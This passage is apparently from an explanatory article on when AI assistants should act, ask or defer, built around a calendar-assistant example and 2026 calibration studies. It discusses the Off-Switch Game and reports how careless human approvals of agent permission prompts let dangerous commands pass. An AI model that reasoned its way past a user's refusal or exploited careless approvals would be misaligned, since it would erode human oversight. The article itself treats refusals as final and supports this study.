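| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
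| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Stating the costs barely helped GPT-5-mini, the smaller model, unless it also reasoned before deciding. Even with the best combination, it was wrong about one time in eight, although one line of code can solve the problem.

Fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to nearly 100 percent, including on a film-rating dataset that was not in the training examples. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84 percent across all cost ratios, and to between 48 and 68 percent at a ratio of 4 to 1. The model had learned to use a probability it was given but not to find one itself, so it made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

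### When actions contradict stated probabilities

Asking the model for a probability shows its judgment, but the model may not act on that number. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues gave six small models 200 cases from 20 datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and education. They first asked for the probability of an event five times and averaged the answers. Then they asked for a decision based on the same evidence, using five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them, such as a bet or an insurance policy.

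When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Mentioning payoffs in the prompt also shifted the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 on average, beyond the random variation between answers. The evidence had not changed, so these shifts are errors. They are three to five times the 0.05 margin at the calendar assistant's upper threshold.

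The models often failed to detect when a cost was missing. Without reasoning, they correctly identified which costs the prompt included in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87 percent.

Training improved the models greatly. Those trained to answer directly recognised missing costs in 85 to 99.7 percent of cases, and their probabilities became much more stable. Three of the larger models, trained to write out the calculation, misapplied the costs less than 2 percent of the time on familiar kinds of description. These skills carried over well to new subject areas but less well to new kinds of payoff. On kinds of description left out of training, the models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves 16 to 43 percent of the time, and three of the six models trained to write out the calculation did worse than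 they had with ordinary reasoning before training. A calendar assistant trained on costs in minutes might therefore make mistakes when a user describes costs as favours owed to a colleague.

The training also used each model's own probability as the correct one, so it made decisions more consistent without making the probabilities more accurate.

Larger models are more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 16 versions of each question, covering kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some versions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision with a stated threshold, costs or betting odds. The weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent descriptions, and often required a higher probability before placing a bet. The strongest models largely avoided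 these effects, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds it was given. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 percent as well as all of those answers together did. This is good evidence that the stated number reflects whatever drives the model's decisions, though it doesn't show that the number is correct.

A model's account of its own priorities deserves less trust. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout to make medical diagnoses and to report the costs they placed on each error. The reported costs explained only 24 to 58 percent of the models' decisions. When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability, its decisions fitted a single set of costs much better. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of cases that fitted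 rose from 75 to 100 percent. But adding the probability also changed the costs implied by the decisions, and the models deferred less often. A designer who adds a probability to the prompt may therefore make the assistant more consistent but also more likely to act.

Other information in the prompt can affect a model's decision with little effect on its stated probability. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models questions that nobody can answer reliably in advance, such as whether a share price would rise. The models could give a forecast, search for information or decline. They gave a forecast 6.5 percent of the time when they saw only the question, and 54 percent when they also saw a professional-looking panel of data. Their stated probabilities barely changed. In another experiment, a panel of invented figures had about the same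 effect as a real one.

Aggarwal counted any forecast as a commitment, even one close to 50 percent, which makes the jump less alarming. Most of the forecasts were close to that level, and only 7.5 percent of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50 percent. The result is still a reason to check an assistant's actions as well as its probabilities. A polished invitation with a logo and an agenda might make a model more likely to create an entry without raising its estimated probability that the user wants one.

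Conversely, a model's inclination to act may influence the number it states. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence models expressed in words or numbers was a better predictor of whether they would later stand by an answer than of whether the answer was right. That result comes from models that do not reason before answering.

### How well calibrated frontier models are

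Results from the second half of 2026 suggest that calibration depends heavily on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, it stated a confidence of about 98 percent on most answers but was right about 82 percent of the time. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where models judged a writer's age, its confidence had no detectable relationship to whether it was right.

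If the calendar assistant had the bias from the question-answering test, it would give a probability of 0.98 and send invitations when the true probability was 0.82. Sending them would lose the user 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 1 minute if the assistant asked first.

Overconfidence is the more common error, and newer models still show it. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were overconfident by 18 and 16 points when they checked text for unsupported claims. It also compared specialised judging models across several datasets and found that the dataset explained 58 percent of the variation in their overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15 percent. A model's general reputation for good calibration is therefore weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on a new task.

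Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, when asked to identify the author of a text, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 17.5 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5 percent of the time and stated 43 percent.

Agents also tend to overestimate how likely they are to finish a job. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

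In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it did solve. The selection may explain part of the overconfidence, since a model that picks the problems it gives the highest probabilities will tend to pick ones where those probabilities are too high. An assistant that acts only on its highest probabilities selects its cases in the same way, so it may be more overconfident in those cases than its overall calibration suggests.

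Frontier models are also good but not fully reliable at judging when uncertainty calls for a question. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gave models groups of six closely related decisions, some of which required them to intervene before acting. GPT-6 Astra got 92.6 percent of the individual decisions right, but got all six right in only 65 percent of groups. If its errors were independent, it would get all six right in about 63 percent of groups, so its mistakes look more scattered than the result of one consistent misunderstanding.

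None of these tests required a model to judge whether a user wanted a particular action. They show that large biases are common, but a designer has to measure the bias on the assistant's own task.

### Defining the event

Before measuring anything, the designer needs to decide exactly what the probability refers to. A model might assign a 98 percent probability to an email proposing a meeting, but a much lower one to the user wanting to invite everyone on the email. For the calendar assistant, a usable definition is the probability that the user, on seeing the entry and the invitations, would keep both unchanged. The designer can check this outcome afterwards, unlike a vague one such as "the user wants help".

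For an agent that takes many steps, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the event to be predicted as success on the whole task, given everything that has happened so far, because several next steps may be acceptable and it is unclear what would make a single one correct. This definition suits a decision about whether to continue with a task. A step that could do harm on its own still needs a separate probability, because an agent can complete the task and still send an email the user would have stopped.

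An action can depend on several things being true at once. In the voice-agent example from *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, multiplying three confidences of 0.95 gave about 0.86. The calendar assistant might likewise be 95 percent sure that the meeting is going ahead, that the user will attend, and that it has the right date. Each figure reaches the upper threshold, but at 0.86 the user loses almost 3 minutes on average if the assistant acts, so it should ask.

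Multiplying the three figures assumes that the doubts are independent. If they tend to occur together, the combined probability is higher, but it can't exceed the smallest of the three figures. Even in the most favourable case, the assistant therefore only reaches 0.95, where asking and acting tie. The combined probability also can't be lower than 0.85, because three 5 percent chances of error add up to at most 15 percent. With independent doubts, each figure would have to be about 0.983 for the product to reach 0.95.

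Small biases also build up. If each stated 0.95 is really 0.92, the true product of the three is 0.78, so an overstatement of 0.03 in each figure becomes 0.08 in the result. It is safer to calibrate the combined event directly, by counting how often all three conditions held.

### Calibrating on realistic cases

To calibrate the assistant, the designer collects emails it has not been trained or tuned on, records its probability that the user wants an entry for each, and finds out which entries the user wanted. The designer then groups the emails by probability and calculates the share of entries in each group that users wanted. If users wanted only 88 percent of the entries to which the assistant gave about 0.95, the designer should treat 0.95 as 0.88. With enough cases, the designer can fit a smooth curve to all the groups and use it to correct any probability the assistant gives.

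The proportion of wanted entries in this sample has to match real use. Horvitz first trained LookOut's classifier on messages of which about half were relevant to scheduling. Suppose a classifier trained on such a balanced sample gives an email a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, but only 1 in 10 of the user's emails needs an entry. The training sample had equal numbers of the two kinds of email, but the inbox has 9 that don't need an entry for each one that does, so the odds fall to 19 to 9 and the probability to 0.68. The classifier would have to give 0.994 for the true probability to reach 0.95. This correction assumes that emails of each kind look the same in the inbox as they did in training, so it is better to calibrate on a random sample of real emails where possible.

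Some systems provide probabilities from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to the word "yes", while others provide only a figure that the model writes in its answer. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found that the interface to one frontier model, Astra, refused requests for internal probabilities. A designer can calibrate a written figure in the same way, but it may vary from one request to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and found that about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. Averaging several independent answers reduces this noise but takes more computation.

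Calibration alone is not enough. If users want half of all entries, an assistant that always gives a probability of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated, but it asks about every email, which takes users 1,000 minutes over 1,000 emails. Another assistant might give 0.99 to half of the same emails and 0.01 to the rest, with both probabilities accurate. It would act on the first half and stay silent on the rest, and users would lose only 125 minutes. The designer therefore needs to check that wanted entries usually get higher probabilities than unwanted ones. No correction can fix a model that gives nearly the same confidence every time, as some of the models judging writers' ages did.

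### Checking the range near the thresholds

Overall measures of calibration average over every probability, but an error in a probability matters only when it puts a case on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Claude Fable 5's answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent or more were right 94.8 percent of the time, almost exactly its average confidence. Its 20 answers with a confidence in the 80s had an average confidence of 86 percent but were right only 65 percent of the time. If the calendar assistant were overconfident in the same way, this would do no harm as long as it could ask, because it should ask at either probability. If it couldn't ask, it would act because 0.86 is above the threshold of 0.80, even though the true probability of 0.65 is below it. Acting would lose the user 7 minutes on average, compared with 3.25 for staying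 silent.

The designer should look most closely at cases just above the upper threshold. Suppose 80 percent of the entries the assistant creates without asking have a true probability of 0.99, and the rest have 0.85. The average is 0.96, which looks acceptable, but the assistant should have asked before creating the 20 percent at 0.85.

This check requires a fair number of cases because errors should be rare there. If the assistant creates 59 entries and users want all of them, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. If users don't want one of the entries, the same confidence requires 93 cases. If a wrong action wastes an hour, the tolerable error rate falls to 1 in 60, and the designer needs about 180 cases without an error. A designer who has only 20 cases should let the assistant keep asking, which takes at most 1 extra minute per email, until more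 cases are available.

### Computing the decision outside the model

Once the probability is calibrated, a few lines of code can compare it with the thresholds. The designer should ask the model for its probability in a separate request that doesn't mention the utilities, since stating them shifted the probabilities that the small models gave. The code then applies the utilities the same way every time, and the designer can change them without retesting how the model reacts to new wording.

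The experiments with voice agents support this arrangement. When an audio model decided for itself whether to act, it carried out commands in 41.2 percent of recordings in which people were talking to someone else. The best prompt reduced this to 19.4 percent, and a separate decision step, which used the same model's estimate of whether the speech was meant for it, reduced it to 7.9 percent. However, the separate step asked a question in about a quarter of valid requests. If one question in five failed, it served 79.0 percent of valid requests, compared with 84.7 percent for the best prompt.

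For the most capable models, a prompt that states how much worse one error is than the other may work nearly as well. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, including Horvitz, tested this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), using written medical cases in which the model decided whether to send a patient to an emergency department. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the prompt described one error as 100 times as bad as the other.

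The same study offers a way to set a threshold without correcting the probabilities first. Given an emergency and a non-emergency, the models assigned the higher probability to the emergency 95 to 99 percent of the time, but most were poorly calibrated. The researchers tried different thresholds on cases that doctors had already reviewed and kept the one with the lowest total cost of errors. This method might show that the calendar assistant should act only when its stated probability is above 0.98 to get the results intended at 0.95. It works only if the model ranks cases well and its bias stays the same. The study's main test was also small, because its 64 emergencies came from rewriting each case 16 ways, which implies only four different emergencies.

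### Rechecking after the model changes

A calibration curve or fitted threshold applies only to one model with one prompt. In the test with AI-generated portraits, most of the models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models from July were nearly calibrated. A threshold can become wrong even when the new model is better calibrated. GPT-5.5's confidence was 6.8 points below its accuracy, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.1 points above. If a designer had added 0.07 to GPT-5.5's probabilities to correct them, the same correction would make GPT-5.6 Sol overconfident by more than the 0.05 margin at the calendar assistant's upper threshold.

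The designer should therefore keep the labelled emails and run them again whenever the model, the prompt or the information the model receives changes. A change in the user's needs can also make the old correction wrong. Someone who moves to a job with many more meetings may want entries for a third of their emails instead of a tenth, and a correction based on the old proportion will make the assistant too hesitant. Until the new check is complete, the assistant can ask before every action that sends invitations.

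## Working out what a question is worth

The value of information is how much learning the answer improves the assistant's later decision on average, before subtracting the question cost. To calculate it, a designer starts with the expected cost of the best choice without the answer. They then find the best choice after each possible answer, weight its cost by the probability of that answer, and add the results. Subtracting this sum from the first figure gives the value of information, and a question is worth asking only if the question cost is no higher than that.

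In the calendar example, suppose the assistant asks whether the user wants the entry and can rely on the reply. It then makes no error, so the expected cost after asking is zero. Without the reply, it takes the cheaper of staying silent, which costs pM on average, and acting, which costs (1 − p)F. This gives

Value of information = the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F

At a goal probability of 0.50 the answer is worth 2.5 minutes, and at 0.80 it is worth 4. A question takes 1 minute, and the answer is worth exactly that at 0.20 and 0.95, so these are the lower and upper thresholds.

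The answer is worth most at the action threshold of 0.80, even though the assistant is most uncertain at 0.50. The assistant is equally uncertain at 0.10 and 0.90, but the answer is worth half a minute at 0.10 and 2 minutes at 0.90. An assistant that asks whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed level would ask in both cases or in neither, although a question is justified only at 0.90.

### Questions that cannot change the decision

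Suppose the goal probability is 0.50 and the assistant considers asking whether the user is free on Thursday. A yes would raise the probability to 0.70, a no would lower it to 0.30, and the two replies are equally likely. Both probabilities are below the action threshold of 0.80, so the assistant would stay silent after either reply. The expected loss is 3.5 minutes after a yes and 1.5 after a no. The average is 2.5 minutes, the same as without asking, so the answer has no value for this decision even though it tells the assistant something about the user's week.

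If a yes raised the probability to 0.90 and a no lowered it to 0.10, the assistant would create the entry after a yes and stay silent after a no. The average time lost to errors would fall from 2.5 minutes to 1.25, so the answer would save 1.25 minutes, slightly more than the question takes.

A designer can therefore test a proposed question by writing down what the assistant would do after each reply. If every reply leads to the same action, the assistant shouldn't ask. A request for permission passes this test if the assistant would obey a refusal.

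### Letting the user decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses the same reasoning to work out when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot does not know U, the action's utility to the person, which may be positive or negative. Switching the robot off has a utility of zero.

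If the person knows U and chooses well, the action goes ahead only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of U, counting negative values as zero. Waiting is never worth less to the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. It is worth more than either if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, but the robot gains nothing by waiting if it is certain of U.

The calendar assistant faces a similar choice. Compared with silence, creating an entry saves the user 5 minutes if they want it and wastes 20 if they don't. At a goal probability of 0.95, creating the entry is worth 3.75 minutes on average. Asking a user who answers reliably is worth 4.75 minutes, before subtracting the time the question takes. The 1-minute difference is the value of information.

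This reason to defer gets weaker if the user makes mistakes. If the user gives the wrong reply one time in ten, whether or not they want the entry, letting them decide is worth about 4.2 minutes, which is still better than acting. If they are wrong one time in five, it is worth only 3.6 minutes, and the assistant would do better to act. Deferring and acting are equally good at an error rate of about 17 percent. At a goal probability of 0.80, however, letting the user decide helps as long as they are right more than half the time. The surer the assistant is, the more reliable the user has to be for deferring to be the better choice.

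If the assistant is 95 percent sure and the user errs one time in five, a refusal lowers the goal probability only to 0.83. That is above the action threshold, so an assistant that treated the refusal purely as evidence would send the invitations anyway, which most users would object to. Overconfidence makes this worse, because if the true probability was 0.85 before the question, it is only 0.59 after the refusal, and the assistant should stay silent. A refusal also withdraws permission, however likely it is to be a slip. The designer should make refusals final and use the calculation only to decide whether to ask.

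### When the person may give a poor answer

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) calculated the threshold for asking a question when the answer may be vague or wrong. In their simulation, a robot arm that has failed at a task, such as lifting an object, can choose a repair from its own diagnosis or first ask a person what went wrong. Losses are measured in units of one retry. A correct repair counts as 1, a wrong one adds 10 because the robot has to undo it and start over, and a question counts as 3.

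The person is a script that names the true cause 80 percent of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15 percent of the time, and names a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. After an unhelpful reply the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If p is the probability that this diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

Acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

Asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

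The two are equal when p is 5/8.5, or about 0.59. Below that, the robot should ask.

| Accuracy of the robot's diagnosis | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 7.0 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 80 percent | 3.0 | 4.8 | Act |

With a perfectly reliable person, the threshold would be the upper threshold from the calendar example, 1 − q/F, which is 0.70 here. Poor answers lower it. If v is the share of vague replies and e the share of wrong ones, the formula becomes

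Upper threshold = 1 − (q + eF)/((1 − v)F)

Wrong answers add to the penalty for asking, and vague answers make the robot less likely to gain anything from it. There is no lower threshold because the robot has to attempt some repair. The threshold falls from 0.82 when the penalty for asking is 1 to 0.24 when it is 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna then tested six open models with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters. For each model and type of failure, their reference policy used only the model's accuracy on 25 practice cases. It always asked if that accuracy was below the threshold and never asked otherwise. For failed grasps, two of the models they studied most closely were right about 32 percent of the time, so the policy asked when the penalty for asking was 1 or 3 and acted when it was 6 or 10. The policy switched from asking to acting at a penalty of about 5.3,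 but with so few practice cases, the true switching point could be anywhere from 4.6 to 6.6, so the choice at 6 is less certain than the others.

When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, they did not account for the penalty for asking. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, even when a question carried the same penalty as a wrong repair. At that penalty, it lost 4.6 to 6.3 more units per failure than the reference policy. Llama 3.2 asked only 19 to 29 percent of the time and lost up to 5 units per failure when the penalty for asking was lowest. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11 percent of cases with one prompt and 89 percent with another.

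In principle, a model could beat the fixed policy by asking only in the cases it is likely to get wrong. Pathak and Krishna measured how much of this possible gain each model's confidence could achieve, using whichever measure worked best. Three models achieved none of it and a fourth achieved 8 percent. Qwen gave a confidence of 50 for every failed grasp and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, so any threshold on those numbers would mean always asking or never asking. Pixtral did better, achieving 56 percent of the gain with its internal probabilities, though not with its stated confidence. The fixed policy did well because the models judged individual cases so poorly, and a model with informative confidence should be able to improve on it.

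Questions helped a lot when the models did ask. Four models that were right at most 40 percent of the time unaided chose the correct repair in 70 to 81 percent of the cases where they asked. But the scripted answers named the cause in nearly the same words as the options the models had to choose from. When Pathak and Krishna used hints instead, such as a remark that the object kept sliding out of the robot's fingers, Qwen's accuracy fell from 79 to 54 percent and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77 to 48. The other two lost only a few points.

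A drop in accuracy like Qwen's could make a question not worth asking. At 54 percent accuracy, the average loss from asking a question and making the repair after it is 8.6, compared with 7.8 for a robot that acts at once and is right 32 percent of the time. A calendar assistant that offers "yes" and "no" buttons avoids this problem, but one that asks an open question has to understand replies such as "I'm probably out that week".

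The penalties, the person's error rates and the failures are all artificial, and the models are small. The formula does not depend on any of that, but the finding that the penalty for asking a question does not affect models' decisions may not hold for frontier models.

### Choosing which question to ask

An assistant often has several questions it could ask, and the most natural one may not be the most useful. In the earlier example, the email could equally well mean this Thursday or next, and the calendar assistant is 97 percent sure that the user wants an entry. The assistant could ask "Do you want an entry?" or "Which Thursday?"

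Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model work through this choice as follows:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It calculates the expected utility of each available action and notes the highest. This is the value of acting now.
3. It writes a few candidate questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
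4. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is, revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer, and finds the best action again. The average over the answers is the value of acting after the question.
5. It subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
6. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it, updates its probabilities with the real answer and starts again. Otherwise it takes the best action.

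In the calendar example, the user loses 25 minutes to a wrong date, 20 to clean up and 5 to type the correct entry. On average, the user loses about 12.7 minutes if the assistant acts now, whichever Thursday it picks, and 4.85 if it stays silent, so silence is best without asking. "Do you want an entry?" is worth nothing by itself, because even if the user says yes, the date is still a coin toss and silence is still best. Once the assistant knows which Thursday the email means, it can create the entry with an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, which comes from the small chance that the user didn't want one. "Which Thursday?" is therefore worth 4.25 minutes, or 3.25 after subtracting the minute lost to asking.

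Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains:

| Domain | What the agent had to work out | Value of success |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Which of 100 animals the other player had in mind | 1 |
| Medical diagnosis | Which of 15 conditions a patient had | 10 |
| Flight recommendation | Which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices | Depends on the user's preferences |
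| Online shopping | Which product a user wanted, after details had gone missing from the request | 0 to 1 |

They compared the value-of-information method, which has no setting to tune, with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They searched for the best fixed number and the best threshold. The table gives Gemini's combined scores for the guessing game and medical diagnosis.

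| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90 percent confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90 percent confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50 percent confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes from row to row, which is a weakness of confidence thresholds. A designer who tuned one for questions that burden users little would have to retune it if the burden grew. But the method did worse than the best alternative in the last two rows, and worse than asking nothing in the last row. With accurate estimates this should not happen on average, since the method asks only when it expects the gain to exceed the burden of asking. Gemini must have overestimated what the answers would be worth. Dong and colleagues found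 that the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses, which may be part of the reason.

With GPT-4.1, the method also did well but was not always the best. For flights, it matched a fixed rule that always asked four questions, while asking only 1.5 on average. Choosing questions carefully gains little when the penalty for asking is very small. In the guessing games and diagnoses, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, the rule that always asked the maximum number scored highest, at 14.40 compared with 14.14 for the method.

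Two examples, in which each question deducts 0.05 points, show why the stakes matter. In a diagnosis, the confidence rule stopped at 90 percent after nine questions and was wrong. The other method kept asking because, with a 10 percent chance of losing 10 points, further questions could still save up to 1 point on average, 20 times the deduction for asking one. It reached the correct diagnosis after 13 questions. In the guessing game, the other method stopped at 55 percent after eight questions and was right, while the confidence rule took 17 questions to reach the same answer.

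These tests provide little evidence about harmful actions. A wrong guess or diagnosis scored zero, the same as no success, whereas an unwanted invitation leaves the user worse off. Every question also carried the same penalty, however many the agent had already asked. Although the method has no threshold to tune, someone still has to put the value of success and the penalty for a question on one scale, which is most of what setting a threshold involves.

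The method also evaluates each question on its own. In the earlier example, asking whether the user was free on Thursday was worth nothing because neither reply raised the goal probability above 0.80. Two independent questions of that strength could raise it from 0.50 to 0.84, and together they would be worth about 20 seconds. An assistant using this method would never ask the first, even if each took only 5 seconds.

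### Looking for the answer before asking

Sometimes an assistant can find the answer without asking anyone. The robot could read the force sensors in its wrist at a cost of 0.5. Adding a short text summary of those readings to the camera images raised Qwen's accuracy on failed grasps from 31 to 51 percent. Reading the sensors and then acting cost about 6.4 on average. Asking a person cost about 5.5 when the question itself cost 3, but 8.5 when it cost 6, so reading the sensors was better only at the higher question cost. The calendar assistant can likewise check whether the user has already replied to the email.

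In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied this choice for agents that lack a piece of information, such as the latest delivery date a manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search past records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching until they reply. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

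Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If there is a 60 percent chance that they contain it, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it when they do, the first search has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. The next has a 21 percent chance after one failure and a 14 percent chance after two. An agent with no other work should therefore stop searching and ask after some number of failures. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples with these probabilities, it should ask at once if the penalty for notifying the person is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8.

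It might seem that an agent with other work to do can afford to postpone its question. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose each period of delay costs 1, notifying the person costs 1, their answer costs another 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and one search is enough to find it if they do. The expected total costs are then:

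| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search first, because it would otherwise sit idle. An agent with work left can do that work while the person answers, but searching would take up the period, so it should ask at once and search only if the person is busy. Asking first raises from 50 to 75 percent the chance that the person has to answer, yet it is slightly better overall, so counting questions is a poor way to judge an agent. The difference is small, however, and in this example having other work changes the best first move only if the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42 and about 53 percent.

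### Several agents sharing one person

When one person supervises several agents, answering one question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's own urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer itself always ranks the questions in the best order to answer them.

Their counterexample has three tasks and a person who can answer one question per period. Delaying Task A carries a penalty of 4 per period, but searching has a 75 percent chance of finding its answer. Task B has a penalty of 1 per period, and searching has a 10 percent chance of success. Task C has a penalty of 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply its answer.

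| Tasks waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because B can wait. If C is also waiting, answering A first will probably leave both B and C in the queue. The person should then answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so any score based on each task alone would rank them in the same order and be wrong in one case.

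Calculating the best plan exactly takes too long for more than a few tasks. Wang and colleagues instead add up the loss from each task on its own, then add the extra loss from sharing the person for each pair of tasks. For example, if two agents can only wait for a person who is available half the time, and each period of delay means a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, the less urgent task waits two extra periods and the pair's extra loss is 2.

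On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, this method's loss was within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible on average. It was 18 percent lower than when always asking about the most urgent task, 29 percent lower than when searching once before asking, and 31 percent lower than when asking in random order. Most of that reduction came from planning each task carefully. Coordinating tasks that compete for the person's time, by adding the pairwise losses, reduced the loss by only another 1.1 percent. Coordination helped more as the number of agents grew, and with 48 tasks it reduced the loss by 12 percent.

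Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out simulated purchasing tasks in groups of four. When searching was expensive, coordination saved 11 percent on average if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percent.

In this model every answer is correct and an agent never acts on a guess, so the model cannot show when an agent should stop asking and go ahead. It does show that q, the loss from asking a question, should include the delay to other tasks. If the calendar assistant's question holds up another agent and the user loses 1 minute to that delay, q doubles and the thresholds move to 0.40 and 0.90.

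### What repeated questions do to the answers

So far we have assumed that the tenth question an assistant asks a user in a day is worth as much as the first. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that this is too optimistic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to run a command, but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

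Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If users really want 97 percent of the actions, notice the other 3 percent when prompted, and take 5 seconds to answer each prompt, asking is better than acting whenever an unwanted action would waste more than about 3 minutes.

Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people rather than the same person over time. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check,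 which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even if these limitations moderately biased the result, the true refusal rate would still be low.

A designer can include careless approvals in the thresholds. Let r be the probability that a user approves an entry they don't want, and assume that they always approve the ones they do. Asking then costs q + (1 − p)rF on average, which gives

Lower threshold = (q + rF)/(M + rF)

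Upper threshold = 1 − q/((1 − r)F)

| Chance of approving an unwanted entry | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 10 percent | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 50 percent | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 83 percent | The assistant should never ask | |

Careless approval mostly affects the lower threshold, as does a higher penalty for needless questions. If users approve 10 percent of unwanted entries, increasing the time lost to a wrong action from 20 minutes to 60 raises the lower threshold further, from 0.43 to 0.64.

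The last row uses the testers' rate early in a session. At a goal probability of 0.80, a reliable answer is worth 4 minutes, but an answer at the testers' early rate would be worth only about 40 seconds, falling to about 12 seconds after 50 prompts. Neither would justify a question that takes a minute. People probably judge calendar invitations better than shell commands, so a designer should measure r for the assistant's own questions, for example by occasionally asking about a harmless entry that the user clearly doesn't want.

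If each question makes later answers worse, the assistant should count that harm as part of the loss from asking. Suppose one more question raises the chance of a careless approval by 0.1 percentage points for each of the next 100 questions, 20 of which concern unwanted entries. If each unwanted entry loses the user 20 minutes, the added expected loss is 0.001 × 20 × 20 minutes, or 0.4 minutes. This raises the total loss from asking from 1 minute to 1.4, so the assistant should drop the questions whose answers are worth least and ask only when the probability that the user wants the entry is between 0.28 and 0.93.

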